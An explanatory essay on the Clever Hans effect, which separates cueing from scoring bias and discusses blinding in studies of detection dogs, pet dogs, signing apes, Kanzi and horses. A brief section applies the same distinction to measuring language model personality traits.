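# Clever Hans, observer expectancy and blind coding, from animal behaviour research to language model traits

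## Two ways an expectation can enter behavioural data

Clever Hans was a Berlin horse that seemed, in 1904, to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. Oskar Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, traced the performance to tiny movements that the horse's questioners made without meaning to. The case became a famous example of how, in any study of behaviour, the expectations of the people running it can help to produce the result they expect.

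An expectancy effect is a change in a result caused by what the people running or scoring the study expect. It can happen in two ways. In cueing, the expectation reaches the subject and changes what it does. In scoring bias, the expectation changes how the behaviour is recorded but not the behaviour itself. Hans was a case of cueing, because he really did stop tapping at the right number.

Riders will recognise cueing from the way a nervous person can unsettle a horse. For *Investigating horse-human interactions* (2009), researchers in Sweden measured the heart rates of 17 horses with 17 riders, and of 10 horses with 20 people leading them, as each pair covered the same 30 metres four times. Just before the fourth pass, the researchers told the rider or leader that an assistant would open an umbrella as the horse went by, but the assistant kept it shut. Only the person's expectation had changed,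 but the horses' heart rates rose, both when ridden and when led. The horses picked up some signal from the person, but the heart rates don't show what it was, and a faster heart rate is not in itself a change in behaviour.

An observer can bias scores without any contact with the animal. In *Observer bias in animal behaviour research*, Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) asked veterinary students to score how heavily cattle were panting on video. The students scored the same footage twice, with the second version slightly altered so that they would not recognise it. For one viewing, the researchers gave them false information about the conditions. Students who heard that the air had been 5 °C warmer than it was gave higher panting scores. The filmed cattle could not respond to the students' expectations, so the difference must have arisen in the scoring.

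Holman, Head and colleagues make much the same distinction in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (2015). They use "observer bias" for cases where the data collector's beliefs influence the recorded outcome. They treat separately cases where a researcher unknowingly gives one group more food, or gives patients in one group different non-verbal signals. Other writers often use "observer bias", "expectation bias" and "confirmation bias" interchangeably.

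The two kinds of distortion are hard to separate when the same person handles the animals and records the results. Holman and colleagues describe an early experiment in which students who believed their rats came from a line bred to solve mazes recorded better performances than students who believed theirs came from a poor line. The experimenters had in fact given the students ordinary rats, assigned at random. Because the students did both jobs, the better scores could have come from gentler handling, lenient timing, or both.

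### The arithmetic of bias

A simple sum helps to keep the parts distinct:

recorded score = uncued behaviour + cueing + scoring bias + random error

Uncued behaviour is what the subject would have done if nobody's expectation had reached it. Random error covers everything that pushes a score up or down without any pattern, such as a passing lorry or a slip of the pen. Most studies compare two groups, and subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

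measured difference = true difference + difference in cueing + difference in scoring bias + leftover random error

where the true difference is the difference in uncued behaviour.

Suppose that an animal shelter tests whether a calming spray makes dogs friendlier to strangers, on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the spray in fact does nothing. The handler knows which dogs have had the spray and holds their leads more loosely, which relaxes them a little. The coder (the person or program that turns behaviour into scores) thinks well of shelter dogs in general, and also believes in the spray. With invented figures, the averages might come out like this:

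| | Sprayed dogs | Unsprayed dogs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncued behaviour | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Cueing by the handler | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Scoring bias: coder likes shelter dogs | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Scoring bias: coder believes in the spray | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Recorded average | 6.8 | 6.0 | +0.8 |

The largest distortion in the table, the full point that the coder adds to every dog's score, does not affect the comparison because it is the same in both groups. The two smaller distortions do not cancel out, and they make a useless spray appear to give a benefit of 0.8 points. If the coder had been a sceptic who marked the sprayed dogs down, the same mechanism could have hidden a real benefit.

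In *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024) had 81 students watch the same video of a pigeon flock and count the pecks of two birds that they picked themselves. Students who said they expected hungry birds recorded about 11.4 pecks a minute, and those who expected well-fed birds recorded about 4.1 fewer. The researchers estimated about 1.3 pecks a minute from a random sample of birds in the video. Both groups of students were far too high, largely because they had picked birds that were busy eating. This shared error cancels when the groups are compared, but the gap of 4.1 remains even though they watched the same flock. It is less certain how much of the gap is due to expectation. The researchers had assigned the expectations at random, by email, and the assigned expectation made no detectable difference; 24 of the students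 reported the opposite of what their email had implied. Since the students reported their expectation along with their counts, some may have decided that the birds were hungry after watching them peck.

Equal bias cancels only in comparisons, and the claim about Hans was that one horse could calculate. A cue equally present in every question could still mislead people about that. Even in comparisons, equal bias may not cancel near the top of a scale, because a lenient coder can add a full point to a dog at 5 but not to a dog at 9.5. The sum is still a good guide to where to look, but it simplifies by treating its parts as independent. A coder has more room to be generous with behaviour that is hard to read, and cueing may make behaviour harder to read.

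### Why more data and good faith are not enough

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical trials, defines bias in its handbook for reviewers as a systematic error, or deviation from the truth. It explains that bias would make many repetitions of a study reach the wrong answer on average, whereas random error makes the repetitions differ from one another. *RoB 2*, a tool for judging the risk of bias in randomised trials, defines bias as a deviation from what a large trial without any flaws would find, so a large trial can still be biased if it has flaws.

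Suppose the shelter dogs' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points within each group. With 20 dogs in each group, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone would typically move it) is about 0.63, so a measured benefit of 0.8 could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 dogs in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.06. The handler and the coder still bias the scores as before, so the measured benefit is still 0.8, but it is now more than twelve standard errors from zero and the false result looks certain.

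Good faith does not protect a study either. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men concluded that nobody was deliberately signalling to Hans. It relied partly on the character of the two men who exhibited the horse, and it was right about deliberate signals. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who led the later investigation, explained in his introduction to Pfungst's book why honesty could not settle the matter. He wrote that conscious states bring bodily changes with them whether we like it or not, and that often only very fine instruments can detect those changes. An honest questioner can therefore make movements that he does not know about and cannot hold back.

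Expectation can also enter through scoring. Holman and colleagues point out that people tend to notice, attend to and remember whatever fits what they already believe. To the observer this feels like ordinary looking, which may be why people find the bias easier to believe of others. For *Opinion of applied ethologists on expectation bias* (2016), Tuyttens, Stadig and colleagues surveyed animal behaviour researchers at a congress, 39 of them before a lecture and workshop on the subject and 51 after. On average, respondents thought that expectation had influenced their own results less than it had influenced similar work by their peers. Delegates who volunteer for a survey on bias may well be more careful than most, but people unaware of their own bias would give the same answer.

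### Who is blind, and to what

Researchers guard against expectancy effects mainly by blinding, which means keeping people from knowing which condition a subject or recording belongs to. Unblinded studies tend to report larger effects, by about 27 per cent in Holman and colleagues' comparison within evolutionary biology.

A blind coder may still be lenient, tired or fond of a particular breed, but cannot adjust their scores according to group. If the dogs that got the spray were chosen at random, the coder's biases affect both groups equally on average, and any remaining imbalance is random error, which shrinks with more data. The same is true of a blind handler's grip on the lead. Holman and colleagues note that blinding also hinders researchers from selectively discarding awkward outliers, and from checking results as they come in and stopping once they look significant. Both habits change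 the record but not the behaviour, so they belong with scoring bias.

Blinding the handler and blinding the coder prevent different errors. If the handler knows the groups and the coder does not, the coder will accurately record behaviour that the handler has already altered. A blind coder would have marked Hans's answers correct. If the handler is blind and the coder is not, the animal behaves naturally, but the coder's expectations bias the record.

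The term "double blind" blurs this distinction because its meaning varies by field. In medicine it usually means that neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting the treatment, since patients may feel better simply because they believe they have taken a drug. Rats have no such expectations, so in animal work the two blind parties are typically the handler and the coder. "Single blind" is more confusing. According to Holman and colleagues, it usually means that the subjects were blind and the data collectors were not, which in a rat study would amount to no blinding at all. Papers can avoid this confusion by stating whether the questioner, handler or coder was blind.

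A report of blind scoring should also specify what the scorer is blind to. *Minimizing Observer Bias in Behavioral Studies* (Burghardt et al., 2012) describes scoring that is blind to treatment, group, or individual. Blinding to the individual is the hardest to arrange and, in personality research, the most important.

### Why trait scores are especially exposed

A trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way that is fairly stable over time and across situations. We might call a dog bold if it approaches strangers in the park, at the vet's and at the front door, this year and next. A single approach isn't enough to show this, because the dog may have smelled food.

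To score an animal's boldness, someone has to decide which acts count as bold, how to weigh a hesitant approach against a brisk one, and how to treat a day when the dog hid under a chair. Expectations can influence each of these decisions. The congress delegates surveyed by Tuyttens and colleagues placed "characterizing animal personalities" among the kinds of recording most open to expectation bias, alongside assessing emotional state, and put noting the occurrence of defined behaviours near the bottom. They also rated four research situations from 1 to 10 for susceptibility. Objective methods with no expectation about the outcome averaged 3.0, subjective methods alone 5.1, strong expectations alone 5.5, and the two together 8.2. These ratings are the opinions of people who do this work, not measurements of bias. The pigeon experiment is a reason not to trust the lower scores too much, since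 counting pecks had looked like the objective part of it.

Trait scores also tend to come from people who know the subject, such as a dog's owner or an ape's keeper. This is reasonable, because they have watched the animal for months in many situations, which a stranger can't do from a ten-minute video. But they can't be blinded to what they already know. If an owner thinks a dog is timid, they may shorten the lead when strangers come near, which is cueing, and may then remember the dog's flinches better than its greetings, which is scoring bias, and both make the dog's score more timid.

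An expectation also keeps pushing the data in the same direction. Random error makes an animal's scores vary from one occasion to the next, which counts against the claim that it has a stable trait. A fixed opinion in the person who handles and scores the animal makes the scores agree across months and places. Researchers look for that agreement as evidence of a trait, but some of it may come from the person's opinion rather than from the animal.

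### The same two routes with a language model

Both routes also exist for a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, even though it cannot see a questioner's posture. Researchers who want to describe a model's "personality" give it written questions and score its answers. Cueing can occur when the wording of a question carries its writer's expectation and changes the model's answer. Scoring bias can occur when the coder, who may be a person or a second model, knows which model wrote the text or what character the researchers told it to adopt, and reads the text accordingly. Unlike with an animal, researchers cannot observe a model's uncued behaviour directly, because it produces no answer without a prompt. They have to estimate that behaviour by varying the prompt and observing what changes. A written cue, unlike a person's posture, is also identical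 every time, so repeating a question many times averages out the randomness in the model's answers but does not reduce the effect of the wording.

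## Handlers and trainers who cue their animals

Like Hans, police dogs, family pets and laboratory apes often work beside a person who knows the right answer, or thinks they do. Researchers have looked for cueing in all of these animals. Some studies found strong hints of it and others found no trace. Some records cannot settle the question because nobody wrote down what the animal itself did.

### Detection dogs

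A detection dog learns to give a signal, called an alert, when it smells a particular drug or explosive. It may sit, lie down, bark or scratch, depending on its training. The handler watches the dog and announces, or "calls", the alert. According to NPR, an alert by a certified dog gives police in most US states the right to search a car.

In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) tested whether handlers' beliefs could affect their dogs' alerts. Eighteen certified dog-and-handler teams searched four rooms of a church they had never visited. The researchers had hidden no drugs or explosives, but they told the handlers that each room might contain up to three of their target scents, and that red paper would mark the location in two of the rooms. One room had red paper, another had hidden sausages and tennis balls as decoys to attract the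 dogs, a third had the paper and the decoys in the same spot, and the fourth had neither.

Each team searched each room twice, for a total of 144 searches. Handlers called 225 alerts, all of them false, and only 21 searches had no alerts. Only one team made no false alerts.

The total number of alerts did not differ reliably between the four rooms, but the red paper changed where the handlers called them, and this hint about the location had more effect than the smell of sausage. AviationPros, a trade publication, reports 32 alerts out of a possible 36 in the room with paper alone, 30 with paper and sausage, and 17 with sausage alone. These figures are too low to include every alert in those rooms, so they are probably counts for the marked or baited spot.

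This finding is narrower than the usual summary, which is that handlers get more false alerts when they believe scent is present. The researchers told every handler that every room might contain scent, so there was no group that expected to find nothing. Expecting scent may explain much of the total of 225 false alerts, but the experiment has no comparison to show how much.

It is also unclear whether the dogs or the handlers made the errors. An observer who did not know how the researchers had set up each room wrote down the location whenever a handler called an alert, but did not record the dog's behaviour, and nobody filmed the searches. Perhaps a handler slowed down or stared at the red paper and the dog took this as a signal to sit, which would be cueing. Perhaps the dog only sniffed the paper and the handler, expecting an alert, took the sniff for one, which would be scoring bias. A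 handler might also have called an alert when the dog did nothing unusual. The handler was both the possible source of the cue and the coder, like the students who handled and timed their own rats. Lit suspected cues such as pointing, nodding and gazing, and UC Davis (2011) reported her call for someone to repeat the study with cameras.

Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, objected that the rooms in the study might not have been free of scent. To make the deception convincing, an experimenter had carried sealed bags of marijuana and gunpowder into each room at the start of the day and set them down briefly by the door. The gunpowder weighed about 170 grams, while many trainers use between one and ten. Lit and her co-authors had already reported that no dog alerted near those doors, and leftover scent would not explain why the alerts clustered around pieces of paper.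 Still, testing the dogs in a room where the bags had never been would have been an easy check. Ensminger wrote a book on police dogs and Papet runs a dog-training company, so they know the work well but also have an interest in its reputation.

They also pointed out that the handlers in the church had an unusually strong reason to expect a find. A police officer at a traffic stop usually has only a hunch, so belief might have a weaker effect there. Many handlers reacted more angrily. Cynthia Otto, who runs a working-dog centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that people felt the researchers had duped them, and Lit could not get handlers to cooperate in further research.

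Nine years later, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) published what they described as the first follow-up, *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*. They filmed 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams, whose owners do scent work as a hobby, searching three areas. The first two areas contained one target scent each and the third contained none. The researchers told half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty, and told the other half nothing about the number of targets.

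In the empty area, 40 per cent of the professional teams and 51 per cent of the sport teams called a false alert, and the handlers' knowledge made no detectable difference. Two of the eight sport handlers who had found both targets, and so should have known that nothing was left, still called a false alert. This is weaker evidence against Lit's result than it looks. With about 20 sport teams in each group, the false alert rates would have had to differ by roughly 30 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. When the researchers asked handlers afterwards how strongly they had expected to find scent in the last area, the two groups gave similar answers, so the instructions may not have changed what the handlers believed. DeChant's team also had not tried to give handlers a false belief.

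Knowing the number of targets did affect how the sport teams searched. Handlers who did not know it spent about 69 seconds longer in the empty area, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. A dog that looks back may be seeking help from its handler, but the researchers counted total glances, not glances per minute, so the longer searches may have contributed to the difference.

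The video also showed that a handler's call is a poor record of the dog's behaviour. When professional teams missed a target, the dogs had sniffed at it for about 9.5 seconds longer than at a comparable spot nearby. The dogs had noticed something but had not given a signal their handlers recognised. For *Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings*, two experimenters scored each video independently and recorded the dog's trained response separately from the handler's mistaken call. Lit's team could have reported how many of the 225 alerts came from the dogs if they had done the same.

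Detection dogs could plausibly learn to read their handlers. In K9 Nose Work Blog's *Is Your K9 Nose Work Dog Working You* (2014), an instructor describes how handlers who know where the scent is reach for the treats just before the dog finds it, stop and face the spot, and hurry past places where they know there is nothing. In training, most of these movements happen only when scent is close and a reward is coming, so dogs can learn to treat them as signals. The same post describes another experiment, in which dogs found target scents regardless of what their handlers believed. False alerts were more common when handlers believed scent was there, but the difference was not statistically significant.

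Some trainers now run tests in which no one present can cue the dog. Fred Helfers, a retired police handler, told NPR that he rolls dice to decide where to hide drugs, so that neither the handler nor the person running the test knows where they are. The dice sometimes produce several empty searches in a row. Helfers recalled new teams failing on these because the handlers could not accept that there was nothing to find and kept working the dog around the car.

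### Pet dogs and their owners

In a pointing task, a person points at one of two containers and the dog chooses which to visit. The owner usually sits behind the dog and holds it until it is time to choose. Dogs do better at this than chimpanzees, and some researchers have taken that as evidence about how domestication shaped dogs' minds. That argument would be much weaker if the owners were influencing the dogs' choices.

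In *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, Schmidjell, Range and colleagues (2012) manipulated owners' beliefs to test whether they cue their dogs. Pfungst had similarly compared questioners who knew Hans's answer with questioners who did not, and the horse was usually right only when the questioner knew. The Vienna researchers tested 69 dogs, putting food in both pots on every trial but telling the owners that only one pot had any. They also told the owners not to influence the dog.

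| Owner's situation | Did the experimenter point? | What the dogs did |
|---|---|---|
| Blindfolded, with earphones | Yes | Followed the pointing more often than chance |
| Believed the food was where she pointed | Yes | The same |
| Believed the food was in the other pot | Yes | The same |
| Knew which pot the experimenter had named | No | Chose at random |

Dogs were no less likely to follow pointing when their owners expected them to ignore it. When nobody pointed, the dogs used no cues from owners who thought they knew the answer. The experimenter did not give the answer away either, although she had named the pot herself and stood in front of the dog. The owners do seem to have believed what they were told, because those who thought that pointing marked the empty pot later underestimated how often their dogs had found food.

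In a second experiment, the researchers told owners to direct their dogs as actively as they liked without leaving the chair. Ten of 16 dogs followed these directions more often than expected by chance, but only two of 15 did when the experimenter had first pointed the other way. The owners could therefore influence their dogs' choices only by openly directing them.

The result applies to owners who tried to keep still. The researchers did not measure the owners' movements, and they excluded dogs whose owners broke the rules by directing them. In an earlier pointing study, Marc Hauser's team discarded nearly a fifth of its trials because people had made mistakes of this kind, but it did not test whether the mistakes changed the dogs' choices. Ordinary owners may interfere more than the Vienna volunteers did.

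Another limit is that the dogs had nothing to gain by reading their owners, since either pot gave them food. For years, Hans got a treat when he stopped at the right tap. Twenty trials with food in both pots could not teach a dog to watch for a twitch. A working dog has much more reason to learn this, because its handler decides when to reward it.

### Apes and language

From the 1960s, several American psychologists tried to teach language to apes, which cannot easily produce speech but can use their hands. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a young chimpanzee, Washoe, among people who communicated with her in signs from American Sign Language. In *Teaching Sign Language to a Chimpanzee* (1969), they counted a sign as learned only after three observers had reported her using it spontaneously and appropriately, and observers had then reported such a use on 15 days in a row.

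These observers could see what Washoe was looking at, so they knew which sign to expect. They also had to decide whether a movement of her hands was a sign. For *The Other Side of Silence* (1983), Arden Neisser interviewed a deaf person who had worked on the project and recalled that the hearing staff always recorded many more signs. To a fluent signer, many of the movements they recorded were not signs. This is one person's recollection, but it clearly describes scoring bias.

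The Gardners knew from the case of Clever Hans that they might cue Washoe, and designed a vocabulary test to guard against it. A projector showed her pictures that only she could see. One observer stood with her and asked in signs what each picture was, while another watched through one-way glass. This meant that nobody she could see and nobody scoring her signs knew the answer. She named roughly seven in ten of the 128 pictures correctly, when guessing would have got only a few right.

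Cueing and generous scoring cannot easily explain that result, but the test covered only names for pictured things. Washoe signed her most famous combination, "water bird", when she saw a swan on an ordinary outing with a companion who could also see it. She may have been naming the water and then the bird.

Herbert Terrace at Columbia University wanted to know whether apes could combine signs into sentences, so he had a long series of teachers train a chimpanzee called Nim to sign. Terrace, Petitto, Sanders and Bever (1979) analysed more than 19,000 of Nim's combinations in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* At first the combinations looked like the beginnings of grammar, because certain signs tended to come in certain positions, with "more" usually first.

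Terrace changed his mind when he studied videotapes of the lessons. Most of Nim's utterances followed a prompt from his teacher and often repeated signs the teacher had just made, and he interrupted his teachers far more than children interrupt adults. The teachers had dictated Nim's signs into a recorder during lessons, so the transcripts left out their own signs. The teacher knew the answer, was in full view, and decided both what counted as a sign and when Nim got what he wanted. Unlike the tiny movements that Hans read, the cues were complete signs made in the open, but the teachers had not noticed how much of the conversation they were supplying.

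Terrace found similar patterns in films of other signing apes, including Washoe. Defenders of those projects replied that Nim had learned in a bare classroom with constantly changing staff, conditions that would make any pupil imitate. O'Sullivan and Yeager (1989) later found that Nim signed more spontaneously and interrupted less in relaxed conversation than in drills. This weakens the criticism of how he conversed, but it is not evidence that his combinations of signs had grammar. Terrace's analysis does not undermine Washoe's scores on blind vocabulary tests, because nobody there could prompt her with the right sign.

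Experimenters can more easily hide the person who knows the answer when they test an animal's understanding of language. Kanzi, a bonobo who communicated by pressing symbols on a keyboard, also seemed to follow spoken English. For *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child* (1993), Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them odd enough that he was unlikely to have heard them before. He carried out 72 per cent correctly, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl called Alia. In the later trials the speaker sat behind one-way glass, and the people in the room with Kanzi wore headphones playing music so that they could not hear the request. Kanzi did no worse in these trials.

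That rules out cueing fairly well, but the scoring is weaker. The scorers knew the request when they judged whether Kanzi's action matched it, and they counted some hesitant responses as correct. Coders who watched the tapes without sound and wrote down what he did would have given a stricter test. The objects on offer also sometimes allowed only one sensible action, so he could succeed by catching a couple of words without understanding the grammar.

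Bastos and Krupenye describe the most recent experiment with Kanzi in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, published in *Science* in February 2026. They report that he could identify the location of pretend objects, such as imaginary juice poured between containers. An automated news summary, Particle.news' *Bonobo Kanzi Shown to Track Pretend Objects in Rigorous Science Study*, gives his accuracy as 68 to 69 per cent on the critical trials, for which he got no reward. It also reports that he chose a cup of real juice over a pretend one 77.8 per cent of the time, which suggests that he was not simply mistaken about whether the cups had juice in them.

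The person who pours the imaginary juice knows which cup is supposed to contain it, and Kanzi had to watch the pouring. The risk of cueing therefore depends on who asks him to choose afterwards and where that person looks. The researchers varied the side and order of their actions, which guards against habits such as always picking the cup on the left but does not rule out following a glance. Kanzi got no reward, so he could not learn during the test which glances to follow, though he could have learned this during his four decades with people. A weak cue could explain his 68 per cent accuracy about as well as an imperfect grasp of pretence could.

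Antonio Osuna Mascaró, an animal cognition researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2026), called the study some of the clearest experimental evidence yet for this kind of thinking in another species. Paul Harris, a Harvard psychologist, was more cautious in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, noting that Kanzi followed a pretence people had set up, whereas two-year-olds routinely invent their own. Kanzi died in March 2025, so nobody can repeat the test on him with a blind questioner. According to Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026), the researchers hope to test other apes, including some without his unusual upbringing.

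### What the suspect cases have in common

The doubts are greatest when the animal can see a helper who knows the answer, or believes they do, when it has learned that pleasing this person brings rewards, and when the same person has some freedom to decide what counts as success. Nim's lessons had all these features, as does much police dog work.

A handler's freedom to decide what counts as an alert is easy to overlook. Ensminger and Papet describe a Nebraska case in which a state trooper testified that his dog, Robbie, had alerted to a car by sniffing more intensely. Robbie's trained signal was to scratch, and he had not scratched. The trooper conceded that perhaps only he, or someone else who knew the dog, would have recognised the alert. The court threw out the evidence because it wanted a signal that other people could see. A police handler in Washington State told NPR that his team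 got an alert "about 99 percent of the time", because the officers already knew what was in the car. Even if the officers are usually right, an alert that almost always comes adds very little to what they already suspected.

Removing any one of these features makes an experiment easier to trust. The Gardners hid the answer from Washoe's observers, and the results still supported her reported vocabulary. In Vienna the dogs got food whichever pot they chose, and they chose by putting their nose in a pot, which left owners no room to interpret their behaviour generously. None of these researchers varied the helper's knowledge, the animal's rewards and the strictness of scoring separately within one experiment, so it is still unclear how much each contributes.

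## Reading human cues as a social ability

The studies of detection dogs and signing apes treat an animal's sensitivity to people as a source of error, but other researchers think it is worth studying for its own sake. Hans could not do arithmetic, but he could read slight head movements in strangers as well as in his owner. Fowler (1980), in *The Clever Hans Phenomenon Conference*, called him "a clever observer and communicator, but not a good calculator".

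The Belgian philosopher Vinciane Despret argues for this view in *The Body We Care For* (2004). She points out that Pfungst, besides exposing a mistake, asked why Hans answered some people regularly and others only now and then. He concluded that the successful questioners were at ease with animals, concentrated hard and expected to succeed. Despret calls Hans a "living apparatus" that revealed how people's bodies express their expectations. She argues that later psychologists kept only the warning about influence and came to see it as something to eradicate.

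Despret also thinks that Hans influenced his questioners in turn, teaching them which movements to make. Her best evidence comes from laboratory tests in which Pfungst played the horse's part himself, watching volunteers' heads while they thought of a number. When they thought of zero there, their heads traced a slight ellipse, but in front of Hans they shook their heads slightly, as he did when he gave that answer. She also notes that some questioners failed at first and improved with practice. However, the volunteers may have copied a head-shake they had seen, and Hans may have been learning to read each new person. Testing her view against these explanations would have required recording the questioners' movements from session to session to see whether the people or the horse changed.

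### The 1980 conference

In May 1980 the New York Academy of Sciences held a conference on Clever Hans, organised by Thomas Sebeok, a specialist in signs and communication at Indiana University, and the Harvard psychologist Robert Rosenthal. The proceedings appeared as *The Clever Hans Phenomenon* (1981). Sebeok believed that researchers who claimed to have taught language to apes were repeating the mistake of Hans's owner, who had sincerely believed that his horse could calculate. In *Looking in the Destination for What Should Have Been Sought*, he recounts a case in which successive generations of mice seemed to inherit their parents' training because the experimenter had become a better teacher. Sebeok argued that people look for an ability in the animal when they should look at the human.

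In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Thomas Sebeok and his wife, Jean Umiker-Sebeok, wrote that people ignorant of the history of Clever Hans "are doomed to replicate it endlessly with one animal form or another" (Umiker-Sebeok and Sebeok, 1980). They accused one ape researcher of pursuing an illusion, against expert opinion and the laws of probability.

The conference went badly, at least in Fowler's account, which is openly hostile to Sebeok. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, who later tested Kanzi, said that Sebeok refused to watch a videotape of two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, using symbols to exchange food with no human present. She said he objected to the camera angle without knowing where the camera was. The magician James Randi told the audience that the ape researchers were committing some kind of fraud, then admitted that he had no evidence.

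Sebeok had a strong argument against any ape study in which the trainer knew the answer and stood in view, as Nim's teachers did, but it was much weaker when he extended it to every possible study. Savage-Rumbaugh quoted him as saying that nobody could assess an ape's language without human cueing. If that were true, no result could ever count in the apes' favour. But a tape made without people in the room should at least have been worth watching. Pepperberg (2020) recalls that the doubts spread further, and seemed to count against the idea that the calls of wild primates could have meanings, although wild monkeys have no trainer to cue them.

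### An artefact of what?

The abstract of Despret (2015), a later extract from Despret's work on Hans, calls the Clever Hans accusation "often overstated" and in need of careful differentiation. Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim under test is clear. An artefact is a result of the experimental set-up that someone has mistaken for evidence of something else. The same head movement can therefore be an artefact for one claim and the main evidence for another.

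| Claim about Hans | Role of the questioner's movement | How to test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| He can calculate | Artefact | Remove it, by using a questioner who does not know the answer |
| He responds to people's movements | The thing under test | Vary it, by making the movement after the wrong number of taps |
| He understands that people are telling him something | Relevant, but not enough | Keep the movement the same and vary whether the person is addressing him |

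Hans failed the test in the first row, and his failure supports the claim in the second row but does not settle the third. Hans's questioners tended to raise their heads very slightly when he reached the right number of taps. A horse rewarded for stopping at such a movement can learn to do so without understanding that people have intentions. Despret's phrase "reading bodies" fits a horse with or without that understanding, so her account is better supported as a description of what Hans did than of what he understood.

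The same reasoning applies to the rats that students believed had been bred to run mazes well. Despret suggests that affectionate handling turned these ordinary rats into better learners. If so, their performance is evidence that handling affects learning, though not that breeding had made them clever.

### Horses and human attention

To test whether horses can read people, researchers have to make the human signal part of the design. In *Attributing attention*, Proops and McComb let 36 horses choose which of two people to approach for food, one who was paying attention to the horse and one who was not. Adult horses could tell the two apart even when the only difference was whether the person's eyes were open.

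Proops, Rayner and colleagues (2013), in *The Responses of Young Domestic Horses to Human-Given Cues*, gave the same kind of test to 22 horses under three years old. Each horse made one choice for each kind of signal. When the inattentive person had turned her back, 17 of the 22 horses chose the attentive person. When the two people differed only in head direction, or only in whether their eyes were open, 11 did in each case, as expected from guessing. The horses got no food during these tests. In the warm-up, half of them had taken food from attentive people and half from inattentive people, so the warm-up as a whole could not have taught them that attentive people are the ones who feed them.

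A handler led each horse towards the two people and released it. She could presumably see which of them was paying attention, so she could have cued the horse. The pattern of results makes this unlikely, however, because a handler who was steering the horses would have helped them as much when the cue was the person's eyes as when it was a turned back.

Horses had more trouble with pointing than dogs usually do. Of 25 young horses, 18 went to a bucket when a person pointed at it, but only 13 did when she indicated it with her head and gaze. Adult horses in earlier work had also followed pointing but not gaze. They often went to the outstretched hand first and found the bucket afterwards. Proops and colleagues therefore favour stimulus enhancement as the explanation, meaning that the hand draws the horse's attention to whatever is near it and the horse need not understand the gesture.

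Horses also respond to posture and facial expression. *Horse vision through two lenses*, a review, reports that some horses walk round a person who is facing away to seek eye contact, and that horses may prefer people who stoop over those who stand tall. Another review, *Enhanced Understanding of Horse–Human Interactions to Optimize Welfare*, describes an experiment in which horses' heart rates rose when they saw a photograph of an angry human face. A photograph, unlike a live actor, shows every horse the same expression, but if the person presenting it knows which face it shows, the horse might be responding to that person.

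### Dogs and pointing

Dogs are much better known than horses for following human signals. In *Use of human-given cues by domestic dogs (Canis familiaris) and horses*, McKinley and Sambrook (2000) tested 16 dogs and four horses on the same task. Twelve of the dogs but only one horse could use pointing. Four of the dogs could use the direction of a person's head, and two could use the eyes alone.

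*ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Stevens and colleagues, 2023), a study by an international consortium, tested whether dogs take pointing as communication. It reports data from 20 research sites that followed the same protocol. An experimenter hid food under one of two cups behind a screen, moved the cups a metre apart and pointed at the cup with the food for two seconds. In one block of eight trials, the experimenter first made eye contact with the dog and said its name and "look!" In the other block, the experimenter first looked at the floor and cleared their throat. Researchers call eye contact and address by name "ostensive" signals, meaning signals that a message is coming. If dogs take pointing as communication, they should follow it more readily after an ostensive signal. If they have only learned that hands lead to food, the signal should make little difference.

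The consortium stated this claim first, then designed the experiment to test it. The ostensive signals differed between the two blocks, but the gesture stayed the same, and the throat-clearing gave dogs a sound to attend to when nobody called them. The team also tried to remove every other clue. They taped a treat inside each cup so that both smelled of food, and the protocol required handlers to close their eyes while the experimenter hid the food and pointed. In the four final trials, the cups were clean and nobody pointed. A handler's twitch and an experimenter's pointing are both human signals to a dog, but only the pointing was part of the claim, so the twitch would have been an artefact.

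The 455 dogs in the analysis chose correctly on 53 per cent of trials when they were given ostensive signals with the pointing, 52 per cent when they were not and 51 per cent when nobody pointed. The two pointing results were reliably above the 50 per cent expected from guessing only because there were so many dogs. Pointing had so little effect that comparing the results with and without ostensive signals could not show much about how dogs understand it. The result also does not favour the idea that dogs learn to link pointing with food, since dogs that had learned this well should have followed the hand in both conditions.

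The low figures were surprising because earlier studies of similar gestures had found success rates of around 70 per cent, and a pilot with 61 dogs had found 60 per cent after ostensive signals and 53 per cent without. The consortium suspects that its gesture was hard to see, because the experimenter pointed briefly, with the arm across the body, and did not look at the cup. But some of the earlier gestures were harder in other ways, with the hand four times as far from the cup. Journals' preference for positive results may also have inflated the older figures. Dogs still follow pointing in some settings. *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, published in 2026, reported average success rates of about 76 per cent in Germany, 70 per cent in Mongolia and 67 per cent in Madagascar. Dogs in Vanuatu averaged 59 per cent, which was not reliably above chance.

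The consortium also discovered late in the project that handlers at 12 of the 20 sites had kept their eyes open. At eight of those sites, some handlers had seen where the food went. Dogs at these sites did no better than the others. The dogs chose correctly 53 per cent of the time, so cues from people cannot have helped them much.

### Where the ability comes from

Researchers have three main explanations for why some animals follow human signals. The domestication account holds that people bred dogs, and perhaps horses, from individuals that understood people well, so the ability should appear early and need little practice. The learning account holds that animals acquire the ability by living with people, so it should grow with contact, and wild relatives with the same contact should acquire it too. The association account holds that the animal, however it acquired the ability, has linked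 hands with food and does not treat the gesture as a message. Association is a form of learning, so evidence for it counts against a rich understanding of people but not against the learning account.

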